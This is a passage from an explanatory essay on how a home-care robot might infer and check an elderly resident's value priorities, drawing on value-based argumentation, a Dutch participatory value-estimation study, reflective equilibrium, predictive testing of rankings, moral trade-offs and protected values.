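The calculation also assumes that she has a ranking and that any answer that conflicts with it is noise. If she meant her answer about the frosty steps, a robot that follows the calculated ranking will lie to the caretaker in the situation where she told it not to, so it should first ask her whether she meant it.

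### Arguments with values attached

Computer scientists have worked out formal rules for conversations about values. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Trevor Bench-Capon starts from a standard model in which arguments attack one another and every attack succeeds. He then labels each argument with the value that accepting it would promote or protect. An attack fails if the listener ranks the target's value above the attacking argument's. It succeeds if the two values are the same or the listener has not ranked them.

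Atkinson and Bench-Capon give an everyday example in *Value-based Argumentation*. Sarah can't go on holiday if she buys a new car. If she prefers the holiday, this objection to going fails and she makes do with her old car. Someone who loves cars would give up the holiday.

A set of arguments is defensible if no member defeats another and if, whenever an outside argument defeats a member, some member defeats that argument. If the listener has ranked all the values and no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, there is exactly one largest defensible set.

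Bench-Capon applies this to a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses, he reaches the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, and he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether he was justified and whether he owes her anything.

| | Argument | Value | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Hal may use someone else's property to save his life | Life | b, e |
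| b | Hal must compensate Carla | Property | c |
| c | Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | d, f |
| d | Even starvation does not excuse theft | Property | a |
| e | Using the insulin endangers Carla's life | Life | b |
| f | Nobody should save their own life by endangering another's | Life | a |

With only the first four arguments, the outcome depends on the ranking. If life comes first, b fails to defeat a, and a defeats d. With d defeated, c defeats b, so Hal was justified and owes nothing. If property comes first, b and d survive, and Hal is at fault if he cannot pay.

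The last two arguments change this. If life comes first, b fails to defeat e, so e defeats a. Nothing then defeats d or f, and f defeats c, so b survives. If property comes first, b defeats both a and e, so d and f again survive and c is again defeated. Arguments b, d and f therefore survive under either ranking. Bench-Capon calls such arguments objectively acceptable, and he concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it.

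The name is a little too strong, because the result depends on which arguments are on the list. If Carla were a pharmacist who did not need insulin herself, e would come off the list and the outcome would again depend on the ranking. The example still shows that some contradictions are harmless. For instance, all three of the resident's tied rankings put safety above privacy, so the robot can settle a conflict between those two values without resolving her cycle.

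### Finding the order from what she insists on

Bench-Capon's method starts from a ranking. In *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) instead work from decisions to a ranking. They adopt the philosopher John Searle's view that people usually arrive at their priorities by deciding what to do, and seldom have a finished ranking beforehand.

In their dialogue, a person first sorts the arguments into those they insist on keeping, those they reject and those they would accept if necessary. An "opponent" then puts forward arguments that defeat something the person wants to keep. A "proponent" replies on the person's behalf, using the first of these moves that is available:

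1. Add an optional argument that defeats the attacker without any new commitment about values.
2. Rank the threatened argument's value above the attacker's.
3. Add an optional argument and rank its value above the attacker's.
4. Add an optional argument that clashes with those already kept, along with whatever preferences make them compatible.

The moves are in this order so that the person commits to as little as possible. The accumulated preferences form a ranking, usually a partial one.

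Bench-Capon and colleagues replay Hal's case with separate values for each person's life and each person's wealth. Suppose both have money, and Hal insists on taking the insulin and compensating Carla. The opponent objects that taking the insulin would cost Carla money, so the proponent ranks Hal's life above Carla's wealth. The opponent then objects that compensation would cost Hal money, so the proponent ranks Carla's life above Hal's wealth, and the opponent has no moves left. If Hal insists on keeping his money instead, he has to rank his own wealth above Carla's, which he might not have revealed if asked to list his values.

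Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that the dialogue is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the proponent wins, the arguments kept are defensible under the preferences it has committed to, and those preferences contain no cycle. Completeness means that if some ranking would make the person's chosen arguments defensible, with help from optional ones where needed, the proponent can win, though it may have to backtrack after a bad choice.

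These logical guarantees show that the preferences would justify what the person insists on, but not that the person holds those preferences. A different set might justify it equally well.

If two commitments require opposite orders, the proponent has no legal move and loses. The person then has to reconsider which arguments to keep, and Bench-Capon and colleagues leave how to help with that to later research. The resident is in this situation. She wants the robot to walk beside her to the kitchen, which requires safety above autonomy. A neighbour will let her skip the afternoon quiz only if the robot says she is asleep, and she wants the robot to say so, which requires autonomy above honesty. In the dilemma about the frosty steps, she wants the caretaker to hear the truth, which requires honesty above safety. If those are the only arguments, she can't keep all three answers.

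The first type of move could resolve her contradiction. Suppose she explains that the caretaker is the person who comes when somebody really falls, and that a false alarm might make him slower next time. This argument against the lie is based on safety, as is the argument for lying, so it defeats that argument however she ranks honesty. She can keep her answer about the steps, and the robot no longer needs to put honesty above safety to explain it. Her explanation would also fit her willingness to deceive the repairer, who does not respond to falls.

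The conversation and the calculation would then both give the ranking S, A, H, P, F, but the robot would lie to the caretaker only after the calculation. Her explanation is useful only if it is her own, though, and a robot that read out a list of optional arguments would be supplying her with reasons.

The dialogue can also lead the proponent to make unnecessary commitments. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, show this with three arguments that attack one another in a loop. A property argument attacks a life argument, a second property argument attacks the first, and the life argument attacks the second. The life argument survives whichever value ranks higher. If life does, the attack on the life argument fails. If property does, the life argument's attack on the second property argument fails, and the second property argument defeats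 the first. Yet the earlier dialogue forces the proponent to pick a ranking to defend the life argument. Modgil and Bench-Capon propose a version that lets the proponent withdraw a preference and try another defence. Similarly, a robot should record a priority only if the resident's answers depend on it.

### When choices and reasons point to different values

All this assumes the robot knows which value each of her reasons expresses. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which people's choices suggest one set of priorities and their stated reasons suggest another.

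The study used data from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the market decide or having the municipality take the lead. Participants could also explain their choices in writing, and 876 explained at least one. Annotators had already marked the values in these explanations, and the study used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

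The researchers first ranked a person's values from choices alone, giving each value the points of every option it was relevant to. They then corrected the ranking using the person's explanations. If someone supported an option and mentioned only self-determination, the option's points no longer counted towards unmentioned values that had ranked higher. This follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do, so a value behind a choice should appear among the person's reasons for it.

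Two evaluators read people's choices and stated reasons and judged which of two values each person put first. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged. On those 122, the best method that combined choices and reasons matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. Using reasons alone worked nearly as well as the combination.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the choice-only method was bound to do badly. It treated cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six options, so cost-effectiveness came first or joint first whatever a participant chose. It also linked all five values to the two most popular options, which received about half of the points, so those points could not help to rank the values. The evaluators had also read the same explanations that the better methods relied on, and nobody asked the participants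 whether the rankings were right.

The second half of the study concerned whom to ask for clarification. Liscio and colleagues ranked each person's values once from choices and once from reasons, then compared the two rankings using the Kemeny distance, which adds 2 for each pair of values that the rankings put in opposite orders and 1 for each pair that only one of them ties. The people whose two rankings differed most would be asked first whether the system had understood their reasons. Since the survey was over, the researchers simulated the replies with the annotators' labels.

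This strategy did no better than choosing participants at random. One likely explanation is that it tended to pick people who had written very little. They mentioned few values in their reasons, which left most of the other values tied and put the two rankings far apart even if the person had said nothing contradictory.

A robot with one resident does not have to decide whom to ask, but it can still mistake a short explanation for a conflict. It should also first check whether it has misunderstood the person, as Liscio and colleagues recommend. Their language model scored only 0.64 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well its labels matched the annotators'. If the robot has understood correctly, they recommend that it then offer the person a chance to change the choice or add reasons.

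A contradiction may also arise because the list of values is incomplete. In their earlier paper on value inference, Liscio and colleagues imagine a participant, Amber, whose estimated priorities look odd, possibly because the list leaves out something she cares about. Similarly, the resident might refuse to deceive the caretaker because she is loyal to him. Loyalty is not among the robot's five values, so the robot would have recorded her answer as a choice for honesty.

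### Why she should be free to revise, and free not to

The best-known argument for letting people revise their answers comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes going back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, adjusting either until they fit together, a state he calls reflective equilibrium. A firm judgement about a case can be a good reason to change a principle. Rawls also sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

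In these terms, the resident's answers are the judgements and her ranking is the principle. The calculation always drops an answer to keep the ranking. Rawls would also let her change the ranking, perhaps to "safety before honesty, except with people I rely on". A ranking with an exception is harder to program than a plain list, but it may be closer to what she thinks.

Critics of Rawls object that making moral beliefs agree with one another does not make them true. This objection matters less for a home-care robot, because its task is to find out what the person it cares for believes. A more serious problem is that she might end up giving consistent answers that she does not believe.

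Someone who hears that her answers contradict each other may conclude that she has made a mistake she should correct. The quickest correction is to give up whichever answer seems easiest to change, or whichever one the robot seems to be questioning. The robot could not distinguish this from careful reflection. Earlier experiments also give reason to think that a robot's questions can shift moral judgements without any attempt to persuade. A consistent ranking is mainly needed for the robot's purposes, since the person may have lived with inconsistent priorities for eighty years without difficulty.

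The work described here does not show how often people give way like this. The papers on argumentation prove theorems and involve no human subjects, and the Dutch study did not follow up with its participants.

If the robot says nothing, it will have to break the cycle itself, and she will have no say in how. So it should point out the contradiction, but make it as easy for her to keep her answers as to change them.

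### A script for the robot

The robot can begin by checking its own record:

> Here are three of your answers about what a robot should do in imaginary situations. When you felt dizzy, you wanted the robot to walk beside you, although you had told it to stay where it was. When a neighbour wanted to fetch you for the quiz, you wanted the robot to say you were asleep. When there was frost on the steps, you wanted the robot to tell the caretaker the truth. Is that right?

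If she confirms all three, it continues:

> The robot can't yet work out from these answers what to do when safety, autonomy and honesty all matter at once. You can leave them as they are, change any of them, say what makes one situation different from the others, or come back to this another day. What would you like to do?

In the script, the robot avoids words such as "contradiction" and "mistake", and it never asks "Are you sure?" It explains why it is asking, since otherwise she might leave the answers alone without noticing that they conflict. It repeats all three answers because mentioning only the one about the frosty steps would suggest which to change. If the robot has to raise the matter again, it should present the answers and the choices in a different order. It should not reveal its calculated ranking until she has replied.

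| Her reply | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| It recorded an answer wrongly | Corrects the record and checks whether the cycle is still there |
| One situation is different | Keeps the answer as an exception, with her reason in her own words |
| She changes an answer | Keeps both versions with their dates and asks about the same two values in a new story a week later |
| She leaves all three as they are | Keeps all three and asks which action she would want if the three values conflicted at once |
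| She doesn't know, or would rather not say | Asks once more on another day, then drops the subject |

The new story in the third row is a precaution in case she changed her answers only to satisfy the robot, so the story should not mention the earlier conversation.

Until she replies, the robot can use S, A, H, P, F as a provisional ranking, marked in its records as calculated. In the situations she was asked about, her answers should still override this ranking. For example, if there is frost on the steps tomorrow, the robot tells the caretaker the truth.

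## Testing the ranking, and people whom no ranking fits

The robot's provisional ranking for the resident is safety, autonomy, honesty, privacy, fairness. It agrees with nine of her first ten answers, but that barely tests the ranking, because the robot chose it to fit those answers. If someone answered all ten dilemmas by tossing a coin, the best-fitting ranking would still match 8.7 of the answers on average. To test the ranking, the robot needs answers it did not use to build it.

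### Predicting answers to new dilemmas

Before the questioning starts, the designer sets aside 20 dilemmas, two for each pair of values. Once the robot has a ranking, it predicts the person's answer to each of these dilemmas and records the predictions before asking. Keswani and colleagues similarly call a model accurate if it recovers what a person's choices are based on, or at least reproduces those choices in a large number of comparisons.

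Suppose she gives the expected answer 15 times out of 20, a hit rate of 75 per cent. Whether that is good depends on how well the robot could have predicted her answers without her ranking. The figure for other people's answers is invented for this example.

| Basis for the prediction | Hits out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 10 on average |
| The answer most other people give | 13 |
| Her ranking | 15 |
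| Her own usual answer to each dilemma | About 17 on average |

If she answered at random, the ranking would match 15 or more of her 20 answers about 2 per cent of the time, and 14 or more about 6 per cent of the time. So 15 is the lowest score that meets the usual 5 per cent standard. But meeting it shows only that she did not answer at random. A ranking chosen at random would match at least 16 of a perfectly consistent person's 20 answers 12 per cent of the time, because each pair of values appears in two dilemmas and ordering the pair correctly matches both answers.

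When nearly everyone agrees on a dilemma, a model of one person's values can hardly predict that person's answer better than the majority's answer does. This was true of the uncontroversial kidney choices in the study by Boerstler and colleagues. On the controversial choices, predicting the more popular patient would have been right for 63 per cent of answers, and predicting each person's own usual answer would have been right for 87 per cent. The dilemmas set aside for testing should therefore be ones that divide people.

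Only dilemmas for which the two methods make different predictions can show which is better. Suppose there are six of these, and the ranking is right about four and the popular answer about two. If the methods were equally good, the ranking would still get at least four right about one time in three, so the robot doesn't yet have good evidence that her ranking predicts her answers better than her neighbours' opinions do.

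**Her agreement with herself limits how well a ranking can be expected to score.** No ranking can be expected to do better than a perfect list of her usual answers. If her stability is 0.86 on every dilemma, that list would score only about 17 on average, with a 14 per cent chance of scoring 15 or less.

To estimate this ceiling, the robot can ask some of the dilemmas twice, but the rate at which her two answers agree is not itself the ceiling. With a stability of 0.86, they would agree only 76 per cent of the time, because either answer could be the unusual one. A designer who mistook 76 per cent for the ceiling would think a hit rate of 75 per cent was almost perfect. If the two answers agree in a fraction *a* of cases, and all the dilemmas are equally difficult for her, the ceiling is (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

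The 95 per cent confidence interval for 15 correct predictions out of 20 runs from 51 to 91 per cent, so the ranking could be barely better than chance or as good as any ranking could be. Narrowing the margin to about 10 percentage points either way would take around 70 dilemmas, too many to ask for this purpose alone. The robot can add to the test gradually by recording its prediction whenever it asks her what to do in a real situation. But it will mostly ask when it is unsure, so these predictions will probably be wrong more often than most.

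The pattern of the misses may be more useful than their total. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, a program that assumed the wrong kind of model for a person kept making relatively many wrong predictions. If the resident's hit rate stays well below her ceiling as she answers more questions, she may not be following a fixed order.

### Reading the ranking back

A ranking can predict her answers even if she would reject it. For example, she may have chosen safety each time because her daughter worries, and wish she had chosen differently. Liscio and colleagues distinguish checking that a system works as intended from checking that its users are satisfied with the result. They argue that people need a way to question what a system has inferred about them. They also consider it an open problem to decide when a result is satisfactory enough to act on.

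The robot can read the ranking back along with some of its consequences and the one exception she has made:

> From your answers, it looks as if you usually put safety first, then deciding for yourself, then honesty, then privacy, then fairness between residents. If you felt dizzy and told the robot to stay where it was, it would walk beside you anyway. If the rail beside your bath was loose, it would falsely tell the repairer that someone had fallen, so that she came straight away. But it would tell the caretaker the truth about frost on the steps, because you wanted it to. Would you change any of this?

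The examples matter because hardly anyone would object to "safety first" in the abstract. Even with examples, she may agree out of politeness. In a stricter version, the robot presents two rankings, hers and one with two neighbouring values swapped, and asks which is more like her. It should present them in random order and give an example of a situation where they lead to different actions.

The robot should stop using a ranking that the person rejects, even if it predicted her answers well, because the robot is supposed to act on her behalf. Her approval is not enough to justify using a ranking that predicted her answers badly. Such a ranking may describe who she would like to be, but it would still lead to actions she has rejected in particular cases.

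### When the amounts matter

Many people will give up some of one value for enough of another, which a ranking alone cannot represent. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested whether such compromises follow a consistent pattern. They gave 1,745 American adults a dilemma about a war that one country is certain to win. Bombing the enemy's civilians would end the war sooner and save soldiers on both sides. The dilemma had 21 versions, in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. In one version, participants could sacrifice no civilians and lose 6 million soldiers, sacrifice 4 million civilians and lose no soldiers, or choose one of three options in between.

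The researchers borrowed a revealed-preference test, which economists use to infer what people prefer from what they choose and turn down. Suppose someone makes the following choices in two of the versions. Each pair of numbers gives civilians spared and soldiers saved, in millions.

| | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| First war | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (2, 2) |
| Second war | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3), (0, 5) | (1, 3) |

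In the first war she chooses (2, 2) over (1, 4), so she finds (2, 2) at least as right. But (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), because it saves a million more soldiers and the same number of civilians. She should therefore find (2, 2) better than (1, 3). Yet in the second war, where she could have either, she picks (1, 3). If she thinks saving more people is better, no fixed way of weighing the two groups can explain both choices. The full test also checks for contradictions across longer chains of choices.

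A participant could produce up to 152 such violations, and simulated people who chose at random had a median of 61. When neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war, 71 per cent of participants had none. That figure slightly overstates their consistency, because someone who picks the same extreme every time cannot contradict themselves. But 64 per cent of participants chose an in-between option at least once, and 59 per cent of those who did had no violations. Among simulated people who were coherent except for one random slip, only 39 per cent had none.

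Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who responded to the number of soldiers saved as the participants did on average, but with each answer drawn separately. These simulated people had a median of 45 violations, so reacting to the numbers alone would not produce such coherent answers. The researchers argue that the results refute the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that moral dilemmas set an inflexible emotion against deliberate reasoning. Greene disputed this, and *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) defended the researchers' argument. The robot's designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the coherence matters here whatever produces it. A more relevant limitation is that participants answered in one online session of about 15 minutes, so the study doesn't show that they would weigh lives the same way a week later.

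If a robot recorded only which value won each time, answers based on coherent weighing could look contradictory. Suppose the resident gives safety a weight of 3, autonomy 2 and honesty 1, and judges what is at stake in three of her dilemmas on a common scale from 0 to 10:

| Dilemma | What is at stake | Weighted comparison | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the kitchen while dizzy | Safety 4, autonomy 4 | 12 against 8 | Safety |
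| Getting out of the quiz | Autonomy 4, honesty 3 | 8 against 3 | Autonomy |
| Frosty steps | Honesty 4, safety 1 | 4 against 3 | Honesty |

These three answers form her cycle, although her weights never changed. The designer tried to match the stakes, but she judged the risk on the steps to be very small. If she thought the loose bath rail was twice as risky, safety would win that comparison by 6 to 4, which also fits her later answer.

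The robot can recognise this kind of weighing by varying the stakes within one story. Her answer should change once, at about the same point each time, and stay changed as the stakes rise further. If it does, the robot should store weights and a description of what counts as one unit of each value.

However, constant weights do not explain compromises. In the first war, each civilian death saves two soldiers, so a person with constant weights should sacrifice all 3 million civilians if she values one civilian less than two soldiers, and none if she values one civilian more. A person who firmly prefers something in between must care less about each additional life saved in one group as more of that group are saved. Similarly, a resident might let the corridor sensor record her three nights a week, but not seven. The robot should offer such options where they exist and store the balance she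 chooses, because a choice between all and nothing would hide her preference.

### When the setting changes the order

Liscio and colleagues give the example of someone who generally values freedom over safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. A resident might likewise put safety first when the robot helps with her medicines, and autonomy first when friends visit.

The war study provides some evidence that people can change their priorities between settings and remain coherent within each. Every participant also answered the 21 versions in a second setting, in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers to estimate the weight given to civilians, where 0.5 means equal concern for both groups. The weight was 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered,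 and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Of the 78 per cent of participants whose judgements changed, about half had no violations in either setting. A robot that pooled their answers from both settings could have wrongly judged them inconsistent.

In the resident's test, misses that cluster in one setting may indicate a second ranking. Suppose ten of the 20 dilemmas were medical and ten social. If all five misses were in the social ones, that would be some evidence of a second ranking, because chance would produce such an uneven split only about 3 per cent of the time. If four were social and one medical, the evidence would be weak, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time.

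The designer has to choose the settings before looking at the misses, because otherwise the robot could divide the dilemmas by room, time of day or who was present until some division looked striking. The robot should also test the suspected second ranking on new social dilemmas.

If the difference persists, the robot should store a separate ranking for each setting. A complete second ranking would require another ten comparisons, but she may reverse only one or two pairs, in which case the robot can keep the rest of the first ranking. The robot also has to determine which ranking applies when settings overlap. If her pill is due while a friend is visiting, the situation is both medical and social, and only she can say which matters more.

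### When the priority is about a pattern of decisions

Some priorities concern how decisions add up. Suppose two of her neighbours, Ruth and Joan, have equal needs, and the robot has one spare hour on Tuesday and another on Thursday. There are four ways to assign them:

| Tuesday | Thursday | Equal shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Ruth | No |
| Ruth | Joan | Yes |
| Joan | Ruth | Yes |
| Joan | Joan | No |

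If the robot asks the resident only who should have Tuesday's hour, her belief in equal shares doesn't give her an answer, because it favours Ruth if Joan will have Thursday's hour and Joan if Ruth will. This example is adapted from a two-case example by Flanigan and Si, who call such a priority inseparable. They prove that answers about single cases cannot reveal an inseparable priority when the two possibilities balance exactly, as they do here. Someone who hardly cares about equal shares can then give the same answers as someone who cares a great deal.

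The robot could then draw the wrong conclusion from a minor preference. Suppose the resident gives equal shares a weight of 0.9 and helping her sister Joan a weight of 0.1. Equal shares cannot settle who should have Tuesday's hour, so she picks Joan because of the smaller weight, and she does the same when the robot asks about Thursday's hour. The robot would conclude that she wants Joan to have both hours. By her own weights, that scores 0.1, while one hour each scores 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

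A slight imbalance in how someone wants the hours divided can also mislead the robot. Under a mild assumption about how people combine the possibilities, someone who wants Joan to have just over half of the hours will favour her on both evenings, and a robot that takes the answers literally will give her all the hours. Flanigan and Si add that inseparable priorities can produce cycles.

These mathematical results describe an idealised person who treats the possible arrangements for the other evening even-handedly. A real resident might assume that Ruth had the last hour, or ask who did. The results also suggest how to detect the problem. If her answers seem random or one-sided until the story mentions whom the robot helped last, and then depend on whose turn it is, she is probably thinking about the pattern. She may also mention turns or shares when she explains a choice.

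Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe in their own words how a system should and should not behave, then using their reasons for later choices to add priorities they forgot. For this resident, the robot could store a rule such as "neighbours with equal needs get equal hours over a month", and keep a tally of each neighbour's hours. Such a rule can still be ambiguous, since "equal hours" might mean exactly equal totals or only that nobody falls far behind. The robot can ask her which she means when the two would lead to different timetables.

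### When someone refuses to trade

A resident may accept trade-offs between privacy and safety almost everywhere but refuse to let the robot film her in the bathroom for any reason. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called values that people refuse to trade *protected values*, in a 1997 paper of that name. Her ranking could put privacy fourth, below safety, because she doesn't much mind the corridor sensor. A robot that followed the ranking would then film her in the bath to make her safer. Putting privacy first would be wrong too, because the robot would then protect her privacy even when she cares more about something else.

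Someone who refuses a trade gives the same answer however high the stakes rise. In the war study, when neither group had wanted the war, 14 per cent of participants never sacrificed any civilians, even when each death would have saved seven soldiers. Some of them might still accept the bombing at a higher ratio, since a person who required each death to save a hundred soldiers would have given the same 21 answers. When the soldiers had volunteered, 36 per cent never sacrificed any civilians, so many of the people who refused every trade in that case accepted some when neither group had wanted the war.

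People may also keep giving the same answer to avoid looking inconsistent. Guzmán and colleagues mention an earlier study of consumer choice that could not use economists as a comparison group. Many economists knew what the test was for, and later admitted that they had picked the same extreme option every time to avoid embarrassing inconsistencies.

The robot should therefore ask her directly, "Is there anything that would make it all right for the robot to film you in the bathroom?" If she says no, it can ask once about a hard case, such as a fall that leaves her unable to answer. She may add an exception or keep the limit, and the robot should accept either without comment.

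The robot should then store a limit it may not cross. The limit should describe an act, such as filming her in the bathroom, because a limit on every loss of privacy would rule out most of the help she wants. Limits can also conflict. If the robot must never film her in the bathroom and must never leave her lying on the floor, it may be unable to check whether she has fallen there without filming her. She can settle this in advance by choosing someone for the robot to call.

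One person may need several of these records. Before acting, the robot should rule out any action that crosses a limit, then apply any stated rule that covers the decision. If more than one action remains, it should use the order for that setting, or the weights if much more is at stake for one value than for the other. Each extra record makes it easier to fit the person's past answers, so the robot should add an order or a set of weights only if it also improves predictions for new dilemmas. The robot should accept a limit simply because she states it, since the situation it covers may never arise in a test.
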